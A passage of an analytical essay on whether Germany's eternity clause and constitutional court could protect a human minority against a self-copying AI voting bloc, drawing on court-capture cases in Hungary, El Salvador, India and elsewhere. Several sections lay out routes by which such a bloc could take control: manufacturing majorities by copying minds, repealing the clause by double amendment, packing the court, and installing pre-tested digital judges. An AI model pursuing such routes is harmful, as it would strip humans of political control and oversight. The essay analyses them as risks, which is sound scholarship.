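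| End the human franchise | Barred | The link between the equal vote and human dignity |
| Weight votes | Barred if some citizens' ballots count for more, arguable if the law changes who counts as one citizen | The equality of citizens |
| Create a right to copy oneself | Allowed, but automatic citizenship for copies is arguable | Nationality law |
| Shift public money to computing | Allowed down to a floor | The minimum that a human needs for a dignified life |
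| Elect an all-AI government | Allowed | Equal access to public office |

Abolishing elections would openly breach the clause, because the Court holds that the people must renew state authority in periodic elections. A careful majority would more likely keep elections and change how often they happen. Article 39, which the eternity clause does not list, sets a four-year term for the Bundestag. The Court would surely uphold an amendment extending the term to five years and strike down one extending it to thirty. In 1951 it struck down a federal statute that had prolonged the terms of two state parliaments without an election, but it has never had to decide how long a term may be if voters agree to it in advance. An AI majority might prefer shorter terms, since four years is a very long time for a fast mind. Weekly elections would satisfy Article 20(2), but human turnout would probably collapse.

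Ending humans' right to vote would conflict with the Court's view that this right comes from human dignity. Taking away their citizenship would achieve the same result less directly. Article 16(1) forbids the state to deprive any German of citizenship. *Naturalizations Obtained by Fraud* (2019) describes this protection as a reaction to the Nazi state's use of nationality law to ostracise unwanted citizens and confiscate their property. Article 16 is not on the protected list either, but an amendment that let the state strip humans of citizenship because they were human would hardly survive a dignity review.

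The harder cases are rules that apply to everyone but exclude mostly humans. An AI bloc could require voters to pass a demanding exam on the week's legislation, or open the polls for one second. The bloc could defend the exam with a respectable reason, that voters should understand what they are voting on, and the 1970 test could then help it. The Court would have to look at who had actually lost the ability to vote, and a judge who cared about dignity would probably do so.

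The Lisbon judgment entitles every citizen with the vote to an equal part in the exercise of state authority, so neither an AI majority nor humans could give their own side extra votes. Shulman and Bostrom's proposal that copies share the vote of their original would meet the same objection once the copies were citizens in their own right.

Defenders of such a cap would point out that German law already tolerates some inequality. Each Land has between three and six votes in the Bundesrat, so small Länder have more votes per inhabitant than large ones, and the Court accepts that democracies may choose different electoral systems. But these departures concern how a system adds up equal ballots, and a rule that counts a copy as a tenth of a citizen is harder to describe that way. Legislators would have a stronger legal case if they acted earlier and defined a mind and all its copies as one citizen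 in nationality law. Each citizen would then have one equal vote, though legislators would still need to address the counting problems that respondents raised in Caviola and Saad's survey.

Nothing in Articles 1 or 20 prevents parliament from giving every citizen a right to copy itself. Digital citizens might claim that they already have this right because Article 2(1) protects the free development of personality, though the rights of others limit that protection. The balance of power would depend on whether the copies were citizens. German citizenship passes mainly from parent to child. If a court or a statute treated a copy as the child of its original, one naturalised AI system could become a million citizens without any further decision by the state. Humans might challenge automatic citizenship because it would let private owners determine who belonged to the people. That challenge would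 be new, and a court might respond that parents have always determined how many citizens there are.

An AI majority could shift public money to computing, since a majority decides the budget and Article 20's commitment to a "social" state leaves it wide discretion. The limit is the right to a dignified minimum of subsistence, which the Court derived from Article 1 together with Article 20 in a 2010 judgment on unemployment benefit. Parliament sets the amount but has to calculate it openly and realistically. For humans, this guarantees food, housing and some part in social life. Pensions could still fall a long way towards the minimum, and the state would not have to fund concert halls. In Shulman and Bostrom's basic-income example, the minimum would limit how far the stipend could shrink, at least for humans who had no other income. This would probably be the most valuable protection the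 clause gave a human minority, since disputes over money are likely to come first.

An all-AI government would be lawful. Article 33(2) makes every German equally eligible for public office according to aptitude, qualifications and professional achievements, and AI candidates could do well by those standards. Only Article 54 would delay it, by requiring the federal president to be at least forty. The president signs bills into law and may refuse to sign one that is plainly unconstitutional, so a human in that post could be a modest check for a few decades. But the eternity clause does not protect Article 54, so the bloc could lower the age.

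### Would permanent defeat breach the clause?

These verdicts follow because the clause protects a form of government. A state in which humans have equal votes, free speech, parties and regular elections meets Article 20's requirements even if humans lose every vote. No article mentions a human majority, and the drafters had no reason to consider one.

The best counter-argument uses the Court's own description of democracy in Lisbon, where the judges wrote that the losing side must have an opportunity to become the majority in later elections. Human minorities usually have that opportunity because opinions change and the next generation disagrees with its parents. If the majority consists of identically motivated AI copies that can double in number before the next election, humans have the opportunity in law but hardly in practice. They could then claim to live under what the Court called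 an "inescapable political power" that citizens are fundamentally incapable of determining.

I doubt this objection would succeed on its own. Germany already has permanent minorities, such as the Danish speakers of Schleswig-Holstein, who will never outnumber other voters, and nobody infers that the state is undemocratic. The Court wanted citizens to be able to join with others who agree with them and vote their rulers out. If digital voters disagreed with one another, humans could find allies among them, and the objection would lose most of its force.

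A narrower version looks better to me. The Court also requires binding decisions to rest on a "freely formed majority will". If an owner selects a mind for its opinions and copies it to win a vote, the resulting bloc arguably has no such will. The complaint would then be about how the majority was manufactured, and humans could raise it while they still had most of the votes. It would be hard to prove. Judges do not ask why human voters hold their opinions, and many people vote as their parents raised them to. A court would need to distinguish designing a voter from raising one, and it would have to apply the same test to digital minds that humans had designed to favour protections for humans.

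### Repealing the clause first

A bloc that disliked these limits could try to remove the clause itself, because Article 79(3) does not list itself among the things it protects. A two-thirds majority might therefore repeal it in one amendment and abolish elections in the next, a manoeuvre called double amendment. Each step alone seems to comply with the text. Turkey's constitution has the same gap, because its Article 4 makes the first three articles unamendable but does not mention itself.

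Whether a rule about amendment can govern its own amendment is an old puzzle. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross gave it its best-known form in *On Self-Reference and a Puzzle in Constitutional Law* (1969), using the amendment article of the Danish constitution. Suppose that the article allows amendment only by procedure P. The legislature then follows procedure P and adopts a new article, which allows amendment only by procedure Q. Written as an argument, the change looks like this:

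1. Only rules made by procedure P can change the constitution.
2. Procedure P produced the rule that only procedure Q can change the constitution.
3. Therefore only procedure Q can change the constitution.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, on which its validity depends. Ross thought no valid inference can work like this, so the amendment article could not authorise its own replacement. Since countries do replace such articles, he concluded that they rely on an unwritten higher rule. Under this rule, people must obey the authority that the amendment article sets up until that authority names a successor, and then obey the successor.

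Ross's solution leaves open whether a bloc could repeal Article 79(3), because that depends on what the unwritten rule contains. The bloc may repeal the clause if the rule requires Germans to obey whatever a two-thirds majority decides about the amending power, but not if it requires them to obey that majority only within the limits set in 1949. Neither logic nor the text determines which of these the rule requires.

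The American philosopher Peter Suber rejected Ross's premise in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990). He argued that legal systems change their amendment rules and lawyers treat the results as valid, so legal validity cannot depend on avoiding such contradictions. A rule is law because people and officials accept it. A repeal of the eternity clause would then be valid if enough of them accepted it. This gives the clause some protection among humans, because a great many Germans would have to accept its repeal. In a country where most citizens were digital minds, the bloc that voted for the repeal could also supply the acceptance. Suber's theory seems to describe legal change well, so the clause would probably give a human minority little protection.

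Roznai avoids the logical puzzle by asking where the power to amend comes from. Building on Sieyès's distinction, *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017) treats it as a power delegated by the people, which its holders cannot enlarge. If I authorise an agent to let my house but not to sell it, the agent cannot delete the words "but not to sell it" and then sell the house. Likewise, a legislature that repeals Article 79(3) exceeds its powers, even though the clause does not mention itself. The Constitutional Court used the same idea in *Lisbon* when it said that the representatives have no mandate to dispose of the constitution's identity, and most German scholars regard the clause as protecting itself.

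This is the most convincing of the three answers, and it closes the gap against an AI majority that acts through parliament. A court can apply it to a majority of any size, without an exact theory of self-reference. But it protects the principal's instructions only against the agent. Roznai also allows more room for amendment when the procedure involves the people more fully, through open deliberation and direct votes, because the process then comes closer to constituent power. A bloc that could win a referendum might cite this to ask for lighter review. Humans would repeat the objection about manufactured majorities, that a vote decided by one owner's copies is neither open nor deliberative.

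### A new constitution

Article 146 of the Basic Law offers a lawful way to replace the Basic Law without amending it. The Basic Law ceases to apply on the day a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect. The founders chose this wording because they regarded the Basic Law as provisional until Germany reunited, and the article remained in revised form after reunification in 1990. It sets no rules on who may call the vote, who drafts the text or how large a majority the new constitution needs.

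If a simple majority in a referendum were enough under Article 146, a united bloc could replace the Basic Law, including its unamendable principles, one doubling before it had the votes to amend the rest. Some German scholars argue that the call for a new constitution must itself pass with two thirds in both chambers, which would make the extra doubling necessary again. The text does not require this, and the first parliament to use Article 146 would strongly influence whether the rule applied.

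If "the people" means the German citizens, as the 1990 judgments on foreigners' votes held, then AI systems that parliament has made citizens belong to the people who may adopt a constitution under Article 146. Humans who wanted to exclude them would have to argue that AI citizens may choose a parliament but not a constitution, and the case law does not support dividing Germans into two classes.

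In Lisbon, the Court left open whether the commitment to dignity, freedom and equality binds even the German people when they give themselves a new constitution in legal continuity with the old one. It also described the Basic Law as having a universal foundation that enacted law cannot amend. A future court could build on those passages and hold that no new constitution may take the vote from humans. They would be harder to use against a constitution that kept everyone's vote and only ended, say, the guaranteed minimum for humans, since the drafters could treat digital and human citizens the same. The judges would also have to rule before the new constitution took effect, because it might not provide for a constitutional court.

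## Can courts enforce the limits against a majority that can remake the courts?

An eternity clause protects a human minority only if judges strike down the amendments that breach it and the government obeys their rulings. Courts have sometimes struck down popular governments' amendments and been obeyed, even in countries whose constitutions have no such clause. In other countries, the majority replaced the judges before they could do this. The outcome seems to depend more on how quickly a majority can change the court, and whether it stays in power long enough to do so, than on the wording of the constitution.

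### Three rulings that governments obeyed

India's constitution has no eternity clause, but its Supreme Court inferred one. Indira Gandhi won a large majority in 1971, and Parliament then amended the constitution to overrule a 1967 judgment that had barred it from curtailing fundamental rights. Kesavananda Bharati, the head of a Hindu monastery in Kerala, was already suing over the state's land reforms, and his case became the test of the new amendments. On 24 April 1973 the Court ruled by seven votes to six that Parliament may amend any article but may not destroy the constitution's "basic structure". The majority reasoned that amending a constitution implies that the old one survives the change. They did not agree on a list of basic features, but the Chief Justice's list included democratic government and the separation of powers.

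The government could accept this judgment because it had lost very little. The Court upheld the land reforms and struck down only a clause that stopped judges from checking whether a law served the redistributive aim Parliament claimed. Gandhi's ministers targeted the judges instead. When the Chief Justice retired the day after the judgment, they passed over the three most senior remaining judges, who had all voted against the government, and promoted A. N. Ray, who had voted for it. The three resigned. In November 1975, during the Emergency, when Gandhi ruled by decree and jailed her opponents, Ray assembled thirteen judges to reconsider Kesavananda, but he dissolved the bench after two days of argument.

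Parliament tried a more direct method in 1976, when it passed an amendment declaring that its amending power had no limits and that no court could question an amendment. Gandhi lost the 1977 election before the Supreme Court ruled on the amendment. In Minerva Mills, decided on 31 July 1980, all five judges struck down both declarations. They held that a limited amending power is itself part of the basic structure, so Parliament cannot use it to give itself an unlimited one. Chief Justice Y. V. Chandrachud, who had been in the minority in 1973, wrote the main opinion. Gandhi was prime minister again by the time of the ruling, but her party did not have two thirds of the upper house.

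Colombia's 1991 constitution allows its Constitutional Court to review amendments only for procedural errors. In 2003 the judges got around this limit by holding that whether Congress has the competence to make a change is itself a procedural question, and that the power to reform the constitution does not include the power to replace it. Two years later they applied this test to an amendment that let President Álvaro Uribe stand for a second term, and approved it.

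Congress then passed a law calling a referendum on a third presidential term, and on 26 February 2010 the Court struck it down by seven votes to two. Some of the grounds were procedural, including that the petition's organisers had spent several times the legal limit and that Congress had reworded the question citizens had signed. The Court also held that a third term would replace the constitution. Its drafters had staggered the terms of the president and the officials who check the president, such as central bank directors and judges, so that no president could choose most of them, and twelve years in office would defeat that design.

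Uribe accepted the ruling the same day, although he was still very popular. The presidential election was three months away, which left no time for another attempt. He could not have changed the Court quickly, since its nine judges serve eight-year terms and the president proposes candidates for only three of the seats. He also had an acceptable successor in Juan Manuel Santos, his former defence minister, who won the election.

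Article 9(2) of the Czech constitution is an eternity clause that forbids changes to the essential requirements of a democratic state governed by the rule of law. Preuss (2019), in *The Eternity Clause*, describes how the country's Constitutional Court used it in 2009. The government had lost its majority and the opposition could not form a government, so the two main parties agreed to hold early elections by passing a constitutional act that shortened that one parliament's term. Miloš Melčák, a member of parliament, filed a complaint. The Court annulled both the act and the president's decision calling the election. It held that constitutional acts must lay down general rules and that parliament needs express authority to pass a one-off measure in this form.

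Two of the Court's fifteen judges, Jan Musil and Vladimír Kůrka, dissented. Musil thought a non-general act was harmless unless its content threatened basic rights, and in a related dissent he warned that lawyers would end up deciding what was good for the state. Critics added that shortening a parliament's term, unlike lengthening it, sends the question back to the voters. According to Preuss, some members of parliament considered declaring the ruling void by resolution, but nobody formally challenged it. The parties instead quickly passed a general rule for dissolving the chamber. The Social Democrats then backed out of early elections, saying they feared another annulment.

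Obeying therefore meant waiting a few months for an election that would have happened anyway. The Court has been more cautious since. In 2013 it declined to review a presidential amnesty. It later refused to review the minimum age of forty for senators because Article 9 restricts only amendments, not the original text. Preuss concludes that the clause is safe only while most politicians and most of the public share the values it protects. If most voters were digital minds, meeting this condition would depend on the values their designers had given them.

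### Replacing the judges

El Salvador's constitution has an eternity clause as well. Article 248 makes alternation in the presidency unamendable, and the Constitutional Chamber, a panel of five Supreme Court magistrates with staggered nine-year terms, was supposed to enforce it. In February 2021 Nuevas Ideas, the party of President Nayib Bukele, won 56 of the 84 seats in the Legislative Assembly, exactly two thirds. On the night of its first session, 1 May 2021, the new Assembly dismissed all five magistrates and the attorney general with 64 votes, including those of smaller allied parties. The Chamber declared its own dismissal unconstitutional within hours, but the ruling had no effect, and police escorted the replacements into the building.

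On 3 September 2021 the new magistrates held that a president could stand for immediate re-election, although a 2014 ruling had required ten years out of office. Bukele won a second term in February 2024 with about 85 per cent of the vote. Parliament had not yet amended the constitution, because the captured court's ruling had made an amendment unnecessary.

The Assembly then changed the amendment rule. Article 248 had required one Assembly to approve an amendment and the next, after an election, to ratify it by two thirds. The outgoing Assembly approved a new version in its last days in April 2024, and its successor ratified it on 29 January 2025, so three quarters of a single Assembly can now amend the constitution. On 31 July 2025 the deputies used this power to approve and ratify, by 57 votes to 3, an amendment that abolished presidential term limits and lengthened the term from five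 years to six. The clause on alternation gave Bukele's opponents a good legal argument, but only the Chamber could have enforced the clause.

Hungary's 2010 majority took longer and dismissed none of the constitutional judges. The old constitution required four fifths of the members of parliament to approve the rules for drafting a new one, but two thirds could amend any provision, including this requirement. Fidesz used its two-thirds majority to repeal the four-fifths rule in 2010, and nobody stopped this double amendment. The party adopted a new constitution the following April.

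According to the Hungarian daily Népszava, Fidesz enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 judges to 15 in the same period and changed the nomination rules so that it could choose new judges alone. It also abolished the right of any citizen to bring a law before the Court. Within three years, judges chosen by Fidesz were a majority. Népszava says the Court has made hardly any decisions against the party's interests over the past decade or so.

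Fidesz also narrowed the Court's powers after losing cases. In October 2010 the judges annulled a retroactive 98 per cent tax on severance payments. Within weeks parliament barred them from striking down budget and tax laws unless the laws breached one of a short list of rights. In December 2012 the judges annulled much of a set of transitional rules, holding that they were not part of the constitution. The following March parliament wrote many of the rules into the constitution and limited the Court to checking whether later amendments had followed the correct procedure. An AI majority in a dispute over basic income would have good reason to take budget and tax cases away from its judges too.

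Other majorities have changed which cases courts may decide. Preuss notes that Slovakia's Constitutional Court invalidated a constitutional amendment in January 2019, although the country has no eternity clause. In December 2020 the Slovak parliament amended the constitution to bar the court from reviewing constitutional amendments. Pakistan's 27th amendment, which both houses of parliament passed in November 2025, moved constitutional cases from the Supreme Court to a new Federal Constitutional Court, whose first judges the government selected. Two Supreme Court judges resigned in protest.

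A court is also vulnerable to officials who fail to act. In Poland the lower house, the Sejm, elects constitutional judges and the president swears them in. In an opinion of October 2026, the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, recommended that the president swear judges in promptly and claim no right to review their election, 24Kurier's *Komisja Wenecka* reports. If the president refuses, the opinion recommends, the judges should be able to complete the oath without him. The Commission's recommendations are not binding.

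### Hungary's new majority

The party that removed Fidesz from power in April 2026 has used the same powers to undo Fidesz's work. Péter Magyar, the new prime minister, had promised to remove the heads of institutions who, he said, served Fidesz and not the public. According to Népszava, he gave them until the end of May to leave, and none did. On 15 June parliament passed a 16th amendment that limits prime ministers to eight years in office, counting from 1990. Charter 97 (2026) reports that this bars Viktor Orbán from returning to the post.

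President Tamás Sulyok, elected by a Fidesz parliament in 2024, sought the Constitutional Court's protection before anyone had published an amendment against him. He asked it whether parliament could end officials' terms by amending the constitution. Seven of the fifteen judges withdrew, citing conflicts of interest. According to Daily News Hungary, the full court needs two thirds of its members, or ten judges, to decide a case. Only eight remained, and the question left the agenda without an answer.

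Hungary's parliament passed the 17th amendment on 13 July by 139 votes to 6, while Fidesz boycotted the session, according to ABC News' *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026). One sentence ended President Sulyok's term the day after the amendment took effect. Sulyok signed it, but complained that his office no longer served as a check on anyone, according to Telex's *Hungarian president signs amendment to Fundamental Law ending his mandate* (2026). The amendment also made constitutional judges retire at 70, barred anyone who had spent twelve years in parliament from standing again, and returned budget and tax laws to the Constitutional Court's jurisdiction.

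The age limit removed four judges on 1 September, including the Court's president, Péter Polt. Magyar Nemzet's *Öt új alkotmánybírót választott a tiszás többség* (2026) reports that the twelve-year cap had already removed a fifth, Csaba Hende, a former member of parliament, and that a sixth, Ágnes Czine, will leave in November. Parliament elected Pál Sonnevend, a law professor, to replace Hende, and then five more judges on 15 September, all for nine years. Sonnevend is now the Court's president.

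But judges from the Fidesz years are still the majority. Népszava expects this to last until 2028, when four twelve-year terms end. Infobae's *El Parlamento de Hungría elige 5 nuevos miembros independientes* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE, gives the same year but attributes the departures to the age limit.

The quorum may matter sooner, because once the sixth new judge takes office in November, the nine earlier appointees will be one short of the ten needed for a full-court ruling. The new judges could then block any such ruling by staying away. There is no sign that they intend to, but seven withdrawals in June ended a case without a judgment. An AI majority could use the same method once it had filled six seats.

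The main defence of these changes is that judges' security of tenure is a means to an end. The *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026), by the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights organisation, argues that tenure protects institutions that check the government, and that it may yield where officeholders have helped to dismantle those checks. The Committee draws on a Venice Commission opinion about Poland that requires public reasons, wide consultation, proportionate treatment and an independent choice of successors. It also points out that the age limit had been in force until 2012. Impeaching the president would have put the case before the court that Fidesz had shaped.

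The constitutional lawyer Nóra Chronowski defended President Sulyok's removal in Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026). She wrote that his protest looked like concern for his own job, because he had signed a 2025 amendment on suspending citizenship without commenting on it. She also noted that the constitution already contained two Fidesz-era clauses ending the terms of named offices. European courts found both of those removals unlawful, which weakens the precedent. Two months later, parliament elected her as one of five constitutional judges, according to HírTv's *Egyhangúlag megválasztották az öt tiszás alkotmánybírót* (2026).

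Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) criticized the government's five-day public comment period and the lack of due process for the people it removed. It compared the age limit with a 2011 Fidesz law that lowered judges' retirement age to 62 to force out senior judges, which the EU's Court of Justice ruled unlawful. In 2013 Fidesz lifted the limit for constitutional judges so that five judges it had chosen could stay. Two majorities have thus changed the same rule in opposite directions, each time to keep or remove particular people.

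The Helsinki Committee supported the removals but shared some of these objections. It read Hungarian law as requiring at least eight days of consultation, and it said the ban on long-serving members of parliament has nothing to do with restoring the rule of law and mostly affects the opposition. In an interview with Infostart, *amit a Tisza Párt tett, az objektív mérce szerint nem védhető* (2026), Fidesz's Balázs Hidvéghi called the changes retroactive political revenge. ČT24's *Maďarský parlament schválil nového ústavního soudce* reports Amnesty International's complaint that one party had again chosen a judge in haste and without consulting anyone.

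In *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, Sadurski (2026) describes the new government as fighting fire with fire and leaves open whether this will be good for Hungarian democracy. The Venice Commission visited Budapest in late October 2026 to examine the amendment, according to Infostart's *Vizsgálódik Magyarországon a Velencei Bizottság* (2026).

Part of the defence is convincing. The age limit is an ordinary rule with a history, and a government that wanted only obedience would hardly have given the Court back its power over budgets. The president's removal is harder to justify. In 2009 the Czech judges cited shortening a particular official's term as an example of what a constitutional act may never do, and the Helsinki Committee accepted the removal but found the government's stated reasons inadequate. The new majority has also kept the rule that suits any majority best, which lets the Court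 review amendments only for procedure.

Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek of the Helsinki Committee think the amendment removed too few judges. In *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* (2026), they would have ended the term of every judge whom Fidesz had elected without meaningful opposition involvement, and given today's opposition a real part in choosing the successors. This is a more principled test than age, but a newly enfranchised AI bloc could turn it against humans by arguing that every sitting judge owed the seat to parliaments in which AI citizens had no say. That would stretch the test, which was meant for a majority that had rewritten the rules to exclude its rivals, but the bloc's lawyers could still cite it as a respectable precedent.

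### What Germany protected in 2024

German politicians had watched governing parties take control of the Hungarian and Polish courts, and they noticed that most of the rules keeping their own Constitutional Court independent were in an ordinary statute. A bare majority in the Bundestag could have added judges or cut their terms. In December 2024 the Bundestag voted 600 to 69 to write the Court's structure into Articles 93 and 94 of the Basic Law, and the Bundesrat agreed the next day. The Basic Law now fixes the number of judges at sixteen, in two senates, or panels, of eight. They serve a single term of twelve years, retire by 68 and stay in office until a successor takes over. The amendment also entrenched the binding force of the Court's decisions.

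The amendment did not entrench the majority needed to elect a judge. Each chamber elects half of the judges by a two-thirds vote, but that requirement is still in the statute on the Court. The drafters left it there because, if the Basic Law required two thirds, a party with just over a third of the seats could block every election, and nobody could change the rule without that party's consent. The amendment instead allows a federal law to pass the choice to the other chamber if one chamber takes too long.

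| Method of capture | Where a majority or an official has used it | What it would take in Germany since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding judges | Hungary | Two thirds of both chambers |
| Changing terms or the retirement age | Hungary | Two thirds of both chambers |
| Narrowing the court's powers | Hungary, Slovakia | Two thirds, for the types of case that the Basic Law lists |
| Moving cases to a new court | Pakistan | Two thirds of both chambers |
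| Letting one party choose the judges | Hungary | An ordinary statute |
| Keeping new judges out | Poland | One chamber's delay, though the old judges would stay |

For a human minority, the most serious weakness is that the rule for electing judges is only in a statute. The rule requires a two-thirds majority, so human parties with more than a third of the seats can insist on judges they trust. If the Basic Law guaranteed the rule, they would keep this veto until a united bloc held two thirds of the seats. Under a statute, they lose it once the bloc holds more than half, because a simple majority can change the rule. Entrenching the rule would have preserved the veto for one more doubling of the bloc's seats relative to theirs, but it would also have let any minority with more than a third of the seats paralyse elections to the Court in the meantime.

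### Twelve-year terms and doubling times

A court can restrain a patient majority only until enough judges' terms have ended for the majority to replace them. If terms on Germany's constitutional court were evenly staggered, each eight-member senate would get one new judge every eighteen months. A majority that chose every new judge would have four of the eight seats after six years. Four is enough to protect its laws, because a tied senate cannot declare a law unconstitutional. The majority would gain a fifth seat after seven and a half years.

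The table compares this six-year wait with the delay from a two-thirds rule. It assumes that the bloc starts equal in number to the human voters and that its members agree on everything.

| The bloc doubles every | Delay from a two-thirds rule | Digital voters per human when the six years end |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 9 months | 256 |
| 1 year | 1 year | 64 |
| 4 years | 4 years | 2.8 |
| 12 years | 12 years | 1.4 |

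Judges' terms therefore delay a bloc for longer than the two-thirds rule does if the bloc doubles in less than six years. Like a waiting period between two votes, they last a fixed time however fast the bloc grows. In theory, this makes a court with long, staggered terms the best defence discussed so far against a fast-growing bloc.

A bloc that doubles every year has two thirds of the votes a year after it draws level, when each senate has replaced at most one judge. It can then amend Article 93 to add sixteen seats instead of waiting for the judges' terms to end, which cuts the six years to one. Humans keep the other five years only if the sitting judges strike down the amendment and officials obey the ruling.

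It is uncertain whether the German judges would do so. Article 79(3) does not list Article 93 among the provisions it protects. The judges could argue that Article 20 requires courts able to hold the legislature to the constitution, and that a court that a majority has just filled with its own candidates cannot do this. The majority would reply that the Court still existed, with the same powers and more judges, and that the amendment met the 1970 test because a growing caseload was an evidently good reason for it. The judges would need to rule before the new members took their seats. El Salvador's magistrates ruled in time, but their ruling had no effect because the police followed the Assembly.

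Where judges did prevail, they seem to have benefited from the majority's weakness as much as from their own tenure. Gandhi's government lost an election less than four years after Kesavananda, Uribe was a few months from the end of his term, and the Czech parties had little to gain from a fight. Fidesz, by contrast, held office for sixteen years, and its court gave it little trouble for most of that time. Human majorities usually tire or split before they can replace a court, so a six-year delay can be enough to defeat them. A growing AI bloc would instead win a larger share of the vote at each election.

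Digital minds might also be more patient than human politicians because their owners can pause them. A bloc of paused copies would not experience the wait for a judge to retire, though their owner would still have to pay for the hardware and might be in a hurry. But Shulman and Bostrom's point about subjective time implies that a fast mind left running would find six years extremely long, and it might prefer to remove the judges, as El Salvador's legislature did in 2021.

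By waiting, an AI bloc would also get more reliable judges than human majorities have had. Human judges who serve one long, non-renewable term are free to disappoint the people who chose them, as Chandrachud did when he enforced a doctrine he had voted against. A bloc could nominate digital judges once it had repealed the statutory minimum age of forty by a simple majority. It could test a candidate mind on thousands of hypothetical cases before choosing it, then fill each vacancy with another copy.

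## How long have entrenched limits held against determined majorities?

Entrenched limits have seldom lasted long once a majority that wanted them gone took office. Of seven limits that fell between 1788 and 2021, four lasted thirteen months or less against such a majority. One lasted 24 days and another nearly twelve years. The limits were between 7 and 56 years old when they fell, and the oldest was the one that lasted 24 days.

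The best measure of a limit's strength is its holding time, the time from the day a determined majority took office to the day the limit fell. Age is a poor measure because it includes all the years in which nobody in power objected to the limit. Most published statistics measure something closer to age.

### Lifespans, term limits and court rulings

Only half of all national constitutions last longer than nineteen years, according to Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009). The publisher's page for the book gives nine years, which looks like a misprint. Their earlier paper, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), describes the data, which cover 792 constitutional systems in independent states from 1789 to 2006. Governments had replaced 518 of these and suspended 82, and 192 were still in force. Elkins and Ginsburg have since extended the chronology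 to 2025 in the Comparative Constitutions Project's *CCP Data*, but the nineteen-year figure predates that extension.

The average lifespan of constitutions differs greatly by region. Constitute, a website that uses the same project's data, puts it at 25.8 years in Europe and 12.2 in Africa. The lawyer Brian Christopher Jones found a mean of 43 years across 95 constitutions in Western Europe, the United States and Canada.

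None of this measures how long a particular limit lasts. Elkins and colleagues treat a constitution as the same one for as long as politicians change it by its own procedure, so it can outlive its limits. South Korea has thoroughly rewritten its constitution several times in this way. A new constitution can also keep an old limit. Elkins and colleagues also find that constitutions with flexible amendment procedures tend to last longer, which they attribute to ambitious leaders, who will usually amend a constitution if that is easy and may discard it if that is hard. A very strict amendment rule may therefore protect the clause it covers but put the rest of the constitution at some risk.

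Research on presidential term limits comes closer to measuring holding time, because it starts when someone in power has a motive to remove the limit. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) covers 234 occasions since 2000, in 106 countries, when a president's permitted time in office ran out. Presidents or their supporters tried to get around the limit 60 times, which is about a quarter of the occasions, although the abstract says a third. Outside the strongest democracies, about half of the presidents tried. Two thirds of all attempts succeeded.

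None of these presidents simply ignored the constitution. Forty of the attempts relied on amendment, and about 60 per cent of those worked. Five presidents adopted a new constitution and claimed that their earlier terms no longer counted, and all five stayed in office. Colombia's Constitutional Court was the only court that stopped an attempt. Niger's court tried to stop one but failed. Courts helped the president in 30 per cent of the successful cases. Amendments that failed usually did so because of popular resistance, as in Burkina Faso and Paraguay, where protesters set fire to the parliament buildings.

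These results conflict less with older research than they appear to. In *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*, Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins concluded that presidents observe term limits "with remarkable frequency". Most presidents do leave on time, but limits can still fail in most of the cases where a president tries to break them.

When a leader overstays a term limit, the country often replaces its whole constitution. Elkins (2021), in *Term-limit evasions and the non-compliance cycle*, identified 41 Latin American leaders since the mid-nineteenth century who served longer than the constitution had allowed when they first took office. Six relied on an amendment and seven on a new constitution that relaxed the limit. Another fourteen had new constitutions that left the limit unchanged, and probably used them to restart the count of their terms. Elkins found no change in the written constitution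 for the remaining third. Worldwide, leaders who overstayed had about four times the odds of presiding over a new constitution, after adjusting for time in office.

European courts have seldom used entrenchment clauses to stop an amendment. Hein's *Constitutional Entrenchment Clauses as Measures of Militant Democracy* examined 114 decisions between 1945 and 2016 and found 28 in which judges invalidated an amendment under such a clause, mostly in Central and Eastern Europe after 1990. He judged that only about a third of the 28 protected something essential to constitutional government and that the rest wrongly restricted democratic self-rule. His *Constitutional Review of Constitutional Amendments* covers 153 decisions and reaches a similar conclusion, although it also finds that courts mostly held back.

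Hein concludes that entrenchment clauses are not an effective defence of democracy. He classified the cases himself, and lawyers disagree about some of them, such as the Czech ruling of 2009. His method also cannot detect amendments that nobody proposed because of an entrenchment clause. If there were many, the clauses have done more good than the court records suggest.

### The United States, 1781–1788

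The Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, took effect on 1 March 1781. Any change needed the agreement of Congress and then of every state's legislature. Congress had no power to tax, so it asked the thirteen states to let it collect a 5 per cent duty on imports. Rhode Island refused in November 1782. Congress asked again in 1783, and New York blocked the request.

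The reformers then abandoned the procedure. In February 1787 Congress called a convention for the sole purpose of revising the Articles. Rhode Island sent no delegates. The convention opened on 25 May and wrote a new constitution, which would take effect among the ratifying states once nine had approved it. Specially elected state conventions would vote on it instead of the state legislatures, each of which had a veto under the Articles. New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify on 21 June 1788. Elkins and colleagues count the new constitution as a replacement because the founders ignored both their instructions and the existing procedure. In the Federalist Papers, James Madison defended bypassing that procedure, arguing that it was absurd to let one state decide the fate of twelve.

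Rhode Island ratified the Constitution in May 1790 by 34 votes to 32, shortly after the Senate passed a bill to cut off its trade. Its ratification made the states' consent unanimous, but a refusal would no longer have blocked the Constitution.

The unanimity rule in the Articles of Confederation held for a little over four years after Rhode Island's first refusal, while opponents of the rule were still trying to satisfy it. It fell thirteen months after the Constitutional Convention opened. A veto protects its holder only to the extent that others need the holder's agreement. A guaranteed human veto over amendments would have the same weakness if an AI majority wrote a new constitution that took effect without human agreement, leaving humans to choose between joining late and losing access to most of the economy.

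### France, 1884–1940

France adopted the constitutional laws of the Third Republic in 1875, when monarchists were still strong enough to hope for a king. Once republicans controlled both chambers, they added a rule in August 1884 against proposing to revise the republican form of government. Monarchists won about a third of the seats the following year but never came as close again, and the clause had no serious opponent for the next half-century.

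Germany invaded France in May 1940, and Marshal Philippe Pétain became prime minister on 16 June. On 10 July the two chambers, meeting together in Vichy, voted by 569 to 80 to let his government issue a new constitution. The law gave this power to "the government of the Republic", so no member had formally proposed to abolish the republic. The next day Pétain declared himself head of the French State, repealed the article on electing a president of the Republic and adjourned the chambers.

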